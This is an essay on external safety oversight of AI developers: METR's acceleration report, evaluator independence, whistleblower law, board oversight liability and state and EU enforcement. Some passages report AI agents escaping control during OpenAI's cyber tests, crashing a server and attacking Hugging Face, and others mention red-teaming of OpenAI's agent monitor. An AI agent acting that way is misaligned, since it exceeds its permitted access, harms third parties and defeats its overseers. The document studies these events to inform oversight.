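METR published its report on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Similarly, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

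METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave this little weight because the employees had answered informal polls with little effort, and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

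METR had access to unreleased models, and including these newer models made its estimate of the acceleration higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether they affected important evidence. METR also included a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that the report does not make the evidence transparent, in a statement on the redactions that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller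 voran* carries in German. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident. Because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, readers know the conclusion and METR's doubts about it but cannot judge whether another expert would agree.

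Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse. This argument is serious because evidence of what speeds up research also shows others how to speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind a particular cut. The developer could let a second evaluator or a government institute read the full report in confidence and publish only whether it agreed.

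McCandlish also said that this study began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The narrower redaction clause announced in October might have preserved more of the evidence, depending on what "model architecture" means. The term could cover only a model's design, or a developer might stretch it to include training methods. An evaluator should agree on the definition with the developer before signing.

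### What Anthropic did next

On the day its report appeared, METR also published a review, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

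Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The timing is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic, but also with other explanations. Anthropic had the same data and had started the study because it expected progress to keep accelerating. It was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to tell investors about an important change. An earlier draft of the filing that said Anthropic had not met the threshold would be better evidence of METR's influence.

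### Choice, staffing and dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can pick those whose methods or interests suit it. Commercial ties can also complicate the choice. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. A company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even though Goodfire's refusal suggests independence. A government institute or a foundation could instead choose the evaluator from a list of organisations with the necessary skills and security.

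In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Small teams can still find important flaws when the question is narrow. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A single METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. But a team that finds no problem in the part of a company it had time to examine cannot vouch for the rest, so its report should list what it did not examine.

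Developers have little financial leverage over METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR discloses that developers provide it with access and with tokens, the units in which they normally charge for using their models. If a developer withdrew both, METR could still pay its staff but could no longer do much of the work that makes it useful.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its criticism without being asked. METR's record is mildly reassuring, since METR criticised Anthropic's argument in May and still received deeper access than any other evaluator in October. But that is only one case, and Anthropic was under strong public pressure to accept outside scrutiny at the time. METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove, which helps readers judge its reports but does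 not give it another source of access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It added, in the full statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street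 Journal's sources said the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with such an organisation.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

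OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and did not say which information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an employee who talks to an evaluator every day has many chances to reveal too much by mistake.

Whichever account is right, employees who hear about the case may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing. Wang thought colleagues would conclude that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Evaluators would probably never learn what these employees had withheld.

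A contract can reduce this fear by making the rules clear. The developer could tell all staff in writing what they may share with the evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith. If it later dismisses an employee over contact with the evaluator, an independent person could review the evidence in confidence and publish a short finding. This would also protect the developer, because a neutral finding would be more convincing than its own statement.

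### Whether whistleblower laws protect advisers

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees, so they may not cover an adviser. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, forbids developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. As passed, it defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not mention contractors or unpaid advisers. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered both.

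An embedded evaluator might argue that they meet the definition. A METR researcher at Anthropic is an employee and assesses such risks, but is an employee of METR, not of Anthropic. An independent expert on an advisory panel has a weaker case.

Federal law gives advisers some protection in particular situations:

- **Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.** Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to stop an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. This could help an adviser who learns that a developer has lied to investors about its safeguards, but not one whose only concern is that a model is dangerous.
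- **Retaliation by an evaluator.** In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the company's own. If an evaluator dismissed a researcher for reporting fraud at a listed developer, the researcher could sue. The ruling does not clearly stop the developer from ending the evaluator's contract.
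- **Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who gives the same secret to a newspaper.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It covers self-employed people, volunteers and contractors' staff, though only for breaches of EU law in specified areas.

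None of these American laws reliably protects an adviser who reports a lawful but dangerous release, or stops the developer from cutting off the adviser's access afterwards. The contract should therefore state that the adviser's confidentiality duties never prevent a report to an attorney general or safety regulator, and that the developer may not end the agreement because of such a report.

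## Putting safety warnings formally before the board

An adviser who is not allowed to publish a finding can still send it to the developer's directors. Unlike advisers, directors have a duty to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems at the company and respond to them. After a written warning, they will struggle to claim they did not know of the danger, and deliberately ignoring the warning could expose them to liability for failing in their oversight duty.

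### How oversight liability works

The doctrine began with a 1996 Court of Chancery case about the directors of Caremark, a health care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try to ensure that important information reaches it in time. He also called a claim that directors failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, which exculpation clauses do not cover. The stockholders still lost. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million over its employees' failure to comply with the federal Bank Secrecy Act, but the board had put considerable resources into compliance.

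Stockholders can bring two kinds of oversight claim:

- **A no-system claim** alleges that the directors made no real effort to set up any system for reporting problems to the board.
- **A red-flags claim** alleges that the directors knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously failed to deal with it.

In both, stockholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duties. Carelessness is not enough.

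### Blue Bell and Boeing

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) let a no-system claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Blue Bell had ten positive tests in 2014 for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and an outside laboratory reported some of them. The results went to management, but the minutes of that year's board meetings do not mention them. The only food safety news the board received was that an outside sanitation audit "went well". Eight people later fell ill and three died.

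The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, regular government inspections and outside audits. The court held that these showed only what management was doing. The board itself had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require management to report on it, although safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold little but ice cream. Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* points out, so this duty also applies to AI developers that are not publicly traded.

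Vice Chancellor Zurn let both kinds of claim against Boeing's directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). In summer 2018, an engineer who helped run the 737 MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". The warning never reached the board, which had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no channel for employees' safety complaints. On 29 October, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people.

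The red-flags claim concerned what the directors did next. The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the plane's new flight-control software, and a director forwarded a summary to the chief executive. The chief executive told the board that the article was false and the plane was safe, and the directors did not check whether he was right. According to an addendum to their February 2019 minutes, they "decided to delay any investigation". Thirteen days after that meeting, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

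Both courts decided only that the cases could continue. At that stage the judges had to assume that the stockholders' allegations were true, and neither court found the directors liable. The Boeing ruling is still useful to advisers because the directors had learned of the red flag from a crash and a newspaper, not from the company's own reporting system. A letter from an external safety body could also count as a red flag.

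### The duty of officers

The Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed in January 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. According to Millard, Frank and colleagues in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, the court accepted that stockholders had adequately alleged that David Fairhurst, an officer of McDonald's, consciously ignored red flags about sexual harassment. The opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), also discusses officers' role in getting timely information to the board.

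At an AI developer, the chief executive usually decides on releases, so a safety body should address a serious warning to the board and send copies to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the risk. An officer who then hides the warning from the directors may be breaching a duty.

Stockholders would still find it hard to sue that officer. In the Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide fairly whether Boeing should sue the officers.

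### What a written warning changes

A warning makes it harder for directors to rely on management. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, officers and employees, as well as on outside experts, so a board can normally accept a chief executive's assurance that a model is safe. But *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) notes that a board may rely on management if there are no red flags, and that directors who see one must inquire. If a board reads a specific warning from a qualified outsider, asks management about it and accepts a one-line denial, it has a weaker claim to good faith.

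A warning can also leave evidence that stockholders can find. They need specific facts before they sue, because a court will dismiss a complaint that only infers the board's fault from a disaster. Section 220 lets them inspect some of the company's records for this purpose, and Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents this way. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that Delaware courts had gradually extended this right from formal documents to emails and texts.

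Delaware's legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that the change also applies to earlier events, unless the stockholder demanded the records or sued by 17 February 2025. Under the amended Delaware Code, stockholders can normally see the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of the board's actions, and materials given to directors "in connection with actions taken" by the board. For anything else, such as an email between managers, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

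The phrase "actions taken" gives a safety body a reason to ask for a vote. If the directors receive a warning letter and do nothing, the company can argue that the letter was not connected with any action and that stockholders are not entitled to see it. If the directors vote to reject its recommendation, the letter becomes part of the material for that decision. The company may still redact parts unrelated to the stockholder's purpose and require the stockholder to keep the letter confidential.

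An external safety body that owns no stock cannot use section 220 itself. Buying one share might not help, because a stockholder's purpose must relate to their interest as a stockholder, and a wish to protect the public may not qualify. The body can help stockholders by using its publication rights to announce when it sent the board a formal warning and that it received no answer. Stockholders would then know which records to ask for.

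### How favourable advice protects a board

Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely on favourable reports. Suppose a safety body spends three weeks testing whether a model can attack banks and reports that the safeguards are adequate. If criminals later use the model against banks, the report gives the directors a strong defence, provided the body was a suitable expert.

Merely having an external safety body can also help a developer legally. Strine observed that no-system claims usually fail when a board has a relevant committee, receives regular reports or uses outside monitors, auditors or consultants. A developer could therefore set up a safety body, receive its reports every quarter and be much safer from lawsuits without changing any of its releases.

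A body can limit this effect by writing narrow opinions. It should name the version of the model it tested, list the dangers it did not examine, and state that the opinion lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. In the bank example, the directors could not then reasonably rely on the report to dismiss a danger to hospitals.

The body should also insist that its reports reach the directors in full. Blue Bell's managers told the board about the good audit but not the bad laboratory results. If the body approved nine of a developer's safeguards and found a tenth inadequate, the developer's managers could likewise tell the board only about the nine.

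### Two versions of one warning

Suppose a safety body finds that a new model can attack hospital networks. One of its members emails the developer's safety staff:

> We have some concerns about the cyber safeguards and would encourage the team to take another look before launch.

The body could instead write to every director, through the company's corporate secretary:

> 2 March. Between 9 and 20 February we tested the model that you plan to release on 30 March. With all safeguards on, it took control of 7 of 20 simulated hospital networks. The safeguards failed when we split an attack into small requests. Releasing the model in this state would breach section 4 of your published safety policy and could bring lawsuits, fines and the loss of hospital customers. We recommend postponing the release until the model fails to take control of any of the 20 networks. We ask you to vote on this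 recommendation by 16 March and record your reasons in the minutes.

The developer releases the model on 30 March. In May criminals use it to shut down several hospitals, and the developer pays $500 million in compensation. Stockholders consider suing the directors.

| | Email to staff | Letter to the board |
|---|---|---|
| What stockholders can show the directors knew | Nothing, unless someone passed the email on | That the safeguards had failed, how they failed and who was at risk |
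| Evidence of misconduct | None, only "concerns" | A likely breach of the safety policy, and of any law that requires the developer to follow it |
| Records available under section 220 | Probably not the email | The minutes, and the letter if the board voted on it |
| Best claim | No-system, if the board had no way of hearing about safety | Red-flags, if the directors deliberately ignored the letter |

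The email could still have a little value in a lawsuit. In both *Marchand* and the Boeing case, warnings that reached management but not the board helped to show that the board had no reporting system. But a developer whose board has a safety committee and regular reports can easily answer that claim. Stockholders would also probably not see the email unless their suit survived long enough for them to obtain the company's internal documents, so they could not use it to get that far.

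The letter's value in court depends on what the directors did with it. If they never discussed it, or agreed to look into it after the launch, the stockholders have a red-flags claim much like the one against Boeing's board. If the directors questioned the staff, commissioned a second test and released the model because only 1 of 20 attacks now succeeded, the claim will almost certainly fail. But the letter would still have led to a second test and better safeguards.

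### Making the board answer

Delaware law does not generally require a board to reply to an adviser, but a contract can oblige the developer to answer each formal warning, with reasons, by a set date. The directors should give the answer themselves, because a reply from the communications team would not show what the board knew.

The contract could require the corporate secretary to send the full warning to every director within two working days. The board, or a committee of directors, would then have 14 days, or until the launch if that comes first, to accept the recommendation, reject it or order an investigation with a deadline. The minutes should record the vote and the evidence the directors relied on, with the warning attached. The safety body should receive a copy of the decision so that it can point out any mistakes before the launch.

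At OpenAI, the safety body should write to both OpenAI Group's board and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Section 220 covers the records of a company's own board committees and, in some cases, those of its subsidiaries, but does not mention its parent's records. OpenAI Group's other stockholders might therefore be unable to inspect a warning sent only to the Foundation's committee.

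Directors have their own reasons to accept a duty to respond. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal stressed that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they could show to stockholders (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, 2021). The 2025 amendment strengthened the incentive to keep such records. Companies can use its limits on what stockholders may inspect if their board records are thorough and consistent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025).

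But a record may protect directors even if they gave the warning very little thought. The company's lawyers could draft a paragraph stating that the board "carefully considered" the warning, and the directors could approve it in five minutes. A contract can make this harder by requiring the board to address each test result in its answer and name the evidence against that answer.

### Where the legal argument is weak

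The legal case for formal warnings depends on the assumptions that the directors will receive the warning, that it will give them a duty to act, that ignoring it would be bad faith, and that stockholders could prove all this and recover money. A contract can ensure that the warning reaches the directors, but the other assumptions are less certain.

A warning may not give directors a legal duty to act if the company is only taking a lawful risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim against Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses. The court distinguished between failing to stop employees from breaking the law and failing to foresee a bad business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing had to follow detailed safety regulations, but an AI developer may be able to release a dangerous model without breaking any law. The letter in the example is stronger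 because it identifies a broken policy as well as a danger.

Courts may come to treat AI safety as they treat the safety of food and aircraft. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) advises directors that oversight liability may extend to AI, particularly where it is "mission critical" to a company. It cites a 2021 ruling in which the Court of Chancery said that boards' duties must evolve as cybersecurity law and risks develop. AI is as central to OpenAI and Anthropic as ice cream was to Blue Bell, but no Delaware court appears to have applied the oversight doctrine to the release of a model.

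Bad faith is hard to prove even when directors plainly knew of a problem. In March 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, five weeks after it let the claim against Fairhurst go ahead. The judge wrote that fiduciaries "cannot act loyally" if they consciously ignore evidence of harm to the company, according to The D&O Diary's *Breach of Duty of Oversight Claims Against McDonald’s Directors Dismissed* (2023). But JD Supra reports that the stockholders had not adequately alleged bad faith in how the directors dealt with the red flags. Even a weak response is usually enough to defeat a claim of bad faith, so a developer's board could probably order a hurried review, release the model a week later and still defeat such a claim.

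Stockholders also face a procedural obstacle, because the claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. To pursue the claim themselves, stockholders must give specific reasons to doubt that the board could decide impartially, for example that most of the directors could be liable. The McDonald's directors also won on this ground, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

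Even a successful suit would compensate only the company. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but the Delaware claim was about the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost. If a model caused terrible harm but the developer lost little money, the developer's stockholders would have little to recover. An adviser writing to a board should therefore explain what the danger could cost the company as well as how it could harm the public.

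### Whether directors respond anyway

Directors may take a warning seriously even if they would probably win in court. A lawsuit takes years and can make private messages public. The Boeing opinion quotes the directors' emails at length, including one that complained of "another reputational hit" after an emergency landing. Relying on the stockholders' allegations, Zurn also wrote that the board had lied publicly about how it monitored the plane's safety. People who sit on several boards have good reason to avoid this publicity.

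There is little evidence that putting safety warnings formally before a board changes its decisions. Lawyers' advice after the Boeing ruling suggests that boards now keep more careful records, but not necessarily that they take more care over safety. Boeing's board set up its first committee on aircraft safety less than four weeks after the second crash, but regulators had just grounded the plane worldwide, which would have been enough reason to set one up.

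Formal warnings probably affect how a board considers a release more than whether it goes ahead. This can still matter when the chief executive decides by default, because asking for a vote shows the test results to directors who might otherwise never see them. One worried director can then question the staff or ask for a second test.

### The incentive to keep advisers uninformed

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by making sure nobody puts the warning in writing. Larcker and colleagues expect AI monitoring tools to flag many possible problems, and write that boards will have to consider "how not to create a paper trail" that increases their liability. Boards have the same incentive to avoid written warnings from human advisers. A developer could ask for spoken briefings only, give advisers narrow questions, or have its lawyers commission the work and then claim the results are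 legally privileged.

Avoiding records has risks for directors too. No minutes exist of the Boeing board's first call about the Indonesian crash, and Zurn inferred that any evidence in the directors' favour that was missing from the company's records did not exist. A board that received no safety information would invite a claim that it had no oversight system. But a board with a safety committee, regular reports and a few convenient gaps is fairly secure, because courts ask whether the directors tried to set up a reasonable system, not whether it worked well.

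The best protection is to agree on access before there is anything to hide. The contract should let the safety body write to the directors without an invitation, and forbid the developer from routing the body's reports through lawyers to keep them secret. The body should send formal warnings rarely. If it sends forty a year, directors will skim them and the developer's lawyers will see every new test as a source of lawsuits. It could raise ordinary concerns with staff, and write to the board only when a model crosses an agreed danger level or when managers have left a serious problem unresolved for, say, 30 days.

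## Making the role enforceable by public authorities

A stockholder suit over a harmful release compensates the company, not the people the model hurt. Attorneys general and regulators can act for those people, and can also enforce some of a developer's promises about outside oversight, even if the outside body has no contract and no money for lawyers.

OpenAI made such promises directly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. No other leading developer has announced a comparable agreement, but several laws penalise companies that break their published safety commitments or mislead people about them.

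### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise the assets of charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and the Delaware Department of Justice has said that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

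The most important safety commitment preserves the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release or order other measures to reduce a model's risks. The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. This right covers developing models as well as deploying them, so it could extend to a risky test of an unreleased model.

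The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group, and all its members are fiduciaries because they are directors of the Foundation. An external safety body whose members are only advisers cannot copy that arrangement, but it could ask a developer to promise an attorney general that the body will review every high-risk model.

California's attorney general also gained rights to notice and information:

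- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of the Foundation's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- It must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and promptly supply the contract containing the approval right.
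- Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice, at the Foundation's expense.

Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Neither official has a right to notice of a model release, so they could learn about a dangerous launch only when the public does.

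If OpenAI broke the California agreement, the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no penalties, so the main remedy would probably be a court order to comply. The attorney general also reserved all other rights, which include the power to investigate and sue over the misuse of charitable assets. Undoing the restructuring would be a drastic remedy now that investors have relied on it.

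The agreement has no expiry date, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. Few external safety bodies could negotiate terms that durable. But nobody else can enforce it, because its terms apply only to the Foundation and the attorney general.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. This is the only public evidence that it has used its power over releases. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI may accept the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to be worth opposing.

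The attack on Hugging Face raises doubts about how much the committee knows. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this before the attack. The committee later oversaw the company's investigation.

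Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the restructuring to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But the committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. The committee's power to halt tests is of little use if its members do not know that a test has gone wrong.

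### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, in what was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

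The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, but none for breach of the 2025 agreement. Its opening paragraphs mention neither the 2025 commitments nor California's SB 53. The state could still use either as supporting evidence, or argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful practice under its unfair competition law.

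Even so, the case is closely related to the commitments. The defendants include OpenAI Group and the Foundation, whose committee was supposed to oversee safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the quarterly meetings promised in 2025 did not give the state the information it needed.

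OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

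California is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test models safely, the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting individual brochures and other communications as violations.

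The court order may matter more than the money, because a judgment or settlement could require OpenAI to submit its testing to an independent assessor backed by a court's authority.

Facebook's experience is a reason for some caution about that arrangement. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to have its privacy programme independently assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the company's controls effective in its assessment for 2015 to 2017. It did not catch that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data, which Facebook had known since 2015. The order did give the FTC grounds for a penalty, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

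### How SB 53 can enforce a promise to consult

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law does not require a developer to consult anyone in particular or follow the advice it receives. But if a developer promises in its framework to consult a named body and releases a model without doing so, it breaks the framework and therefore the law.

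Compare two versions of such a promise:

> We may seek input from outside experts on the risks of our models.

> Before we release any model that reaches our highest cyber danger level, we will give the Safety Review Panel access to it for 30 days. We will publish the panel's recommendation and our response before the release.

A developer could hardly break the first promise, because the word "may" leaves it free to ask nobody. It would break the second by giving the panel only ten days or by publishing its response a week after launch. An official could prove either breach from dates and documents, without showing that the model was dangerous.

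Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. The model in the earlier contract example made $40 million a week in profit, enough to cover the maximum penalty in about four hours. The attorney general might also treat the breach as an unfair business practice and ask a court to stop it, which would threaten a company in a hurry more than the penalty would.

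Developers can also change their frameworks. They must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but the law does not require them to do so before a release. A developer could remove the promise on 1 March, launch the model on 5 March and publish the new framework at the end of the month. If it left the old promise on its website in the meantime, it might be making a misleading statement about its compliance, which SB 53 also forbids. A developer could close this gap by promising that changes will take effect only 60 days after publication.

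The first public accusation under SB 53 shows why the wording of a developer's safety framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act autonomously for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called a breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more of companies than honesty about a plan they chose themselves. No penalty under the law appears to have followed.

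### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

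The European Union goes further on outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, shows how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The companies must also send the EU's AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

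| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | The developer must describe how it uses third parties | Similar to SB 53 | Signatories of the code must use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, alongside a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
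| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to €600 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. But the fine would be for breaching the AI Act, not the code itself. A developer that ignored the code, which Meta refused to sign in 2025, could argue that it had met its legal duties in another way.

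The AI Act also gives a scientific panel of independent experts the formal power to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand information, have the model evaluated and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The panel's members can prompt this action even though they hold no position at the developer and owe it no fiduciary duty, but the Commission does not have to follow their alert.

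### Claiming oversight that does not exist

A developer that advertises independent oversight it does not have can face lawsuits from officials and investors. Vague claims carry little risk, because courts usually dismiss phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, meaning claims too general to rely on. But "an independent panel reviews every high-risk model before release" is a statement of fact, which is false if the panel reviewed only two of the last five such models.

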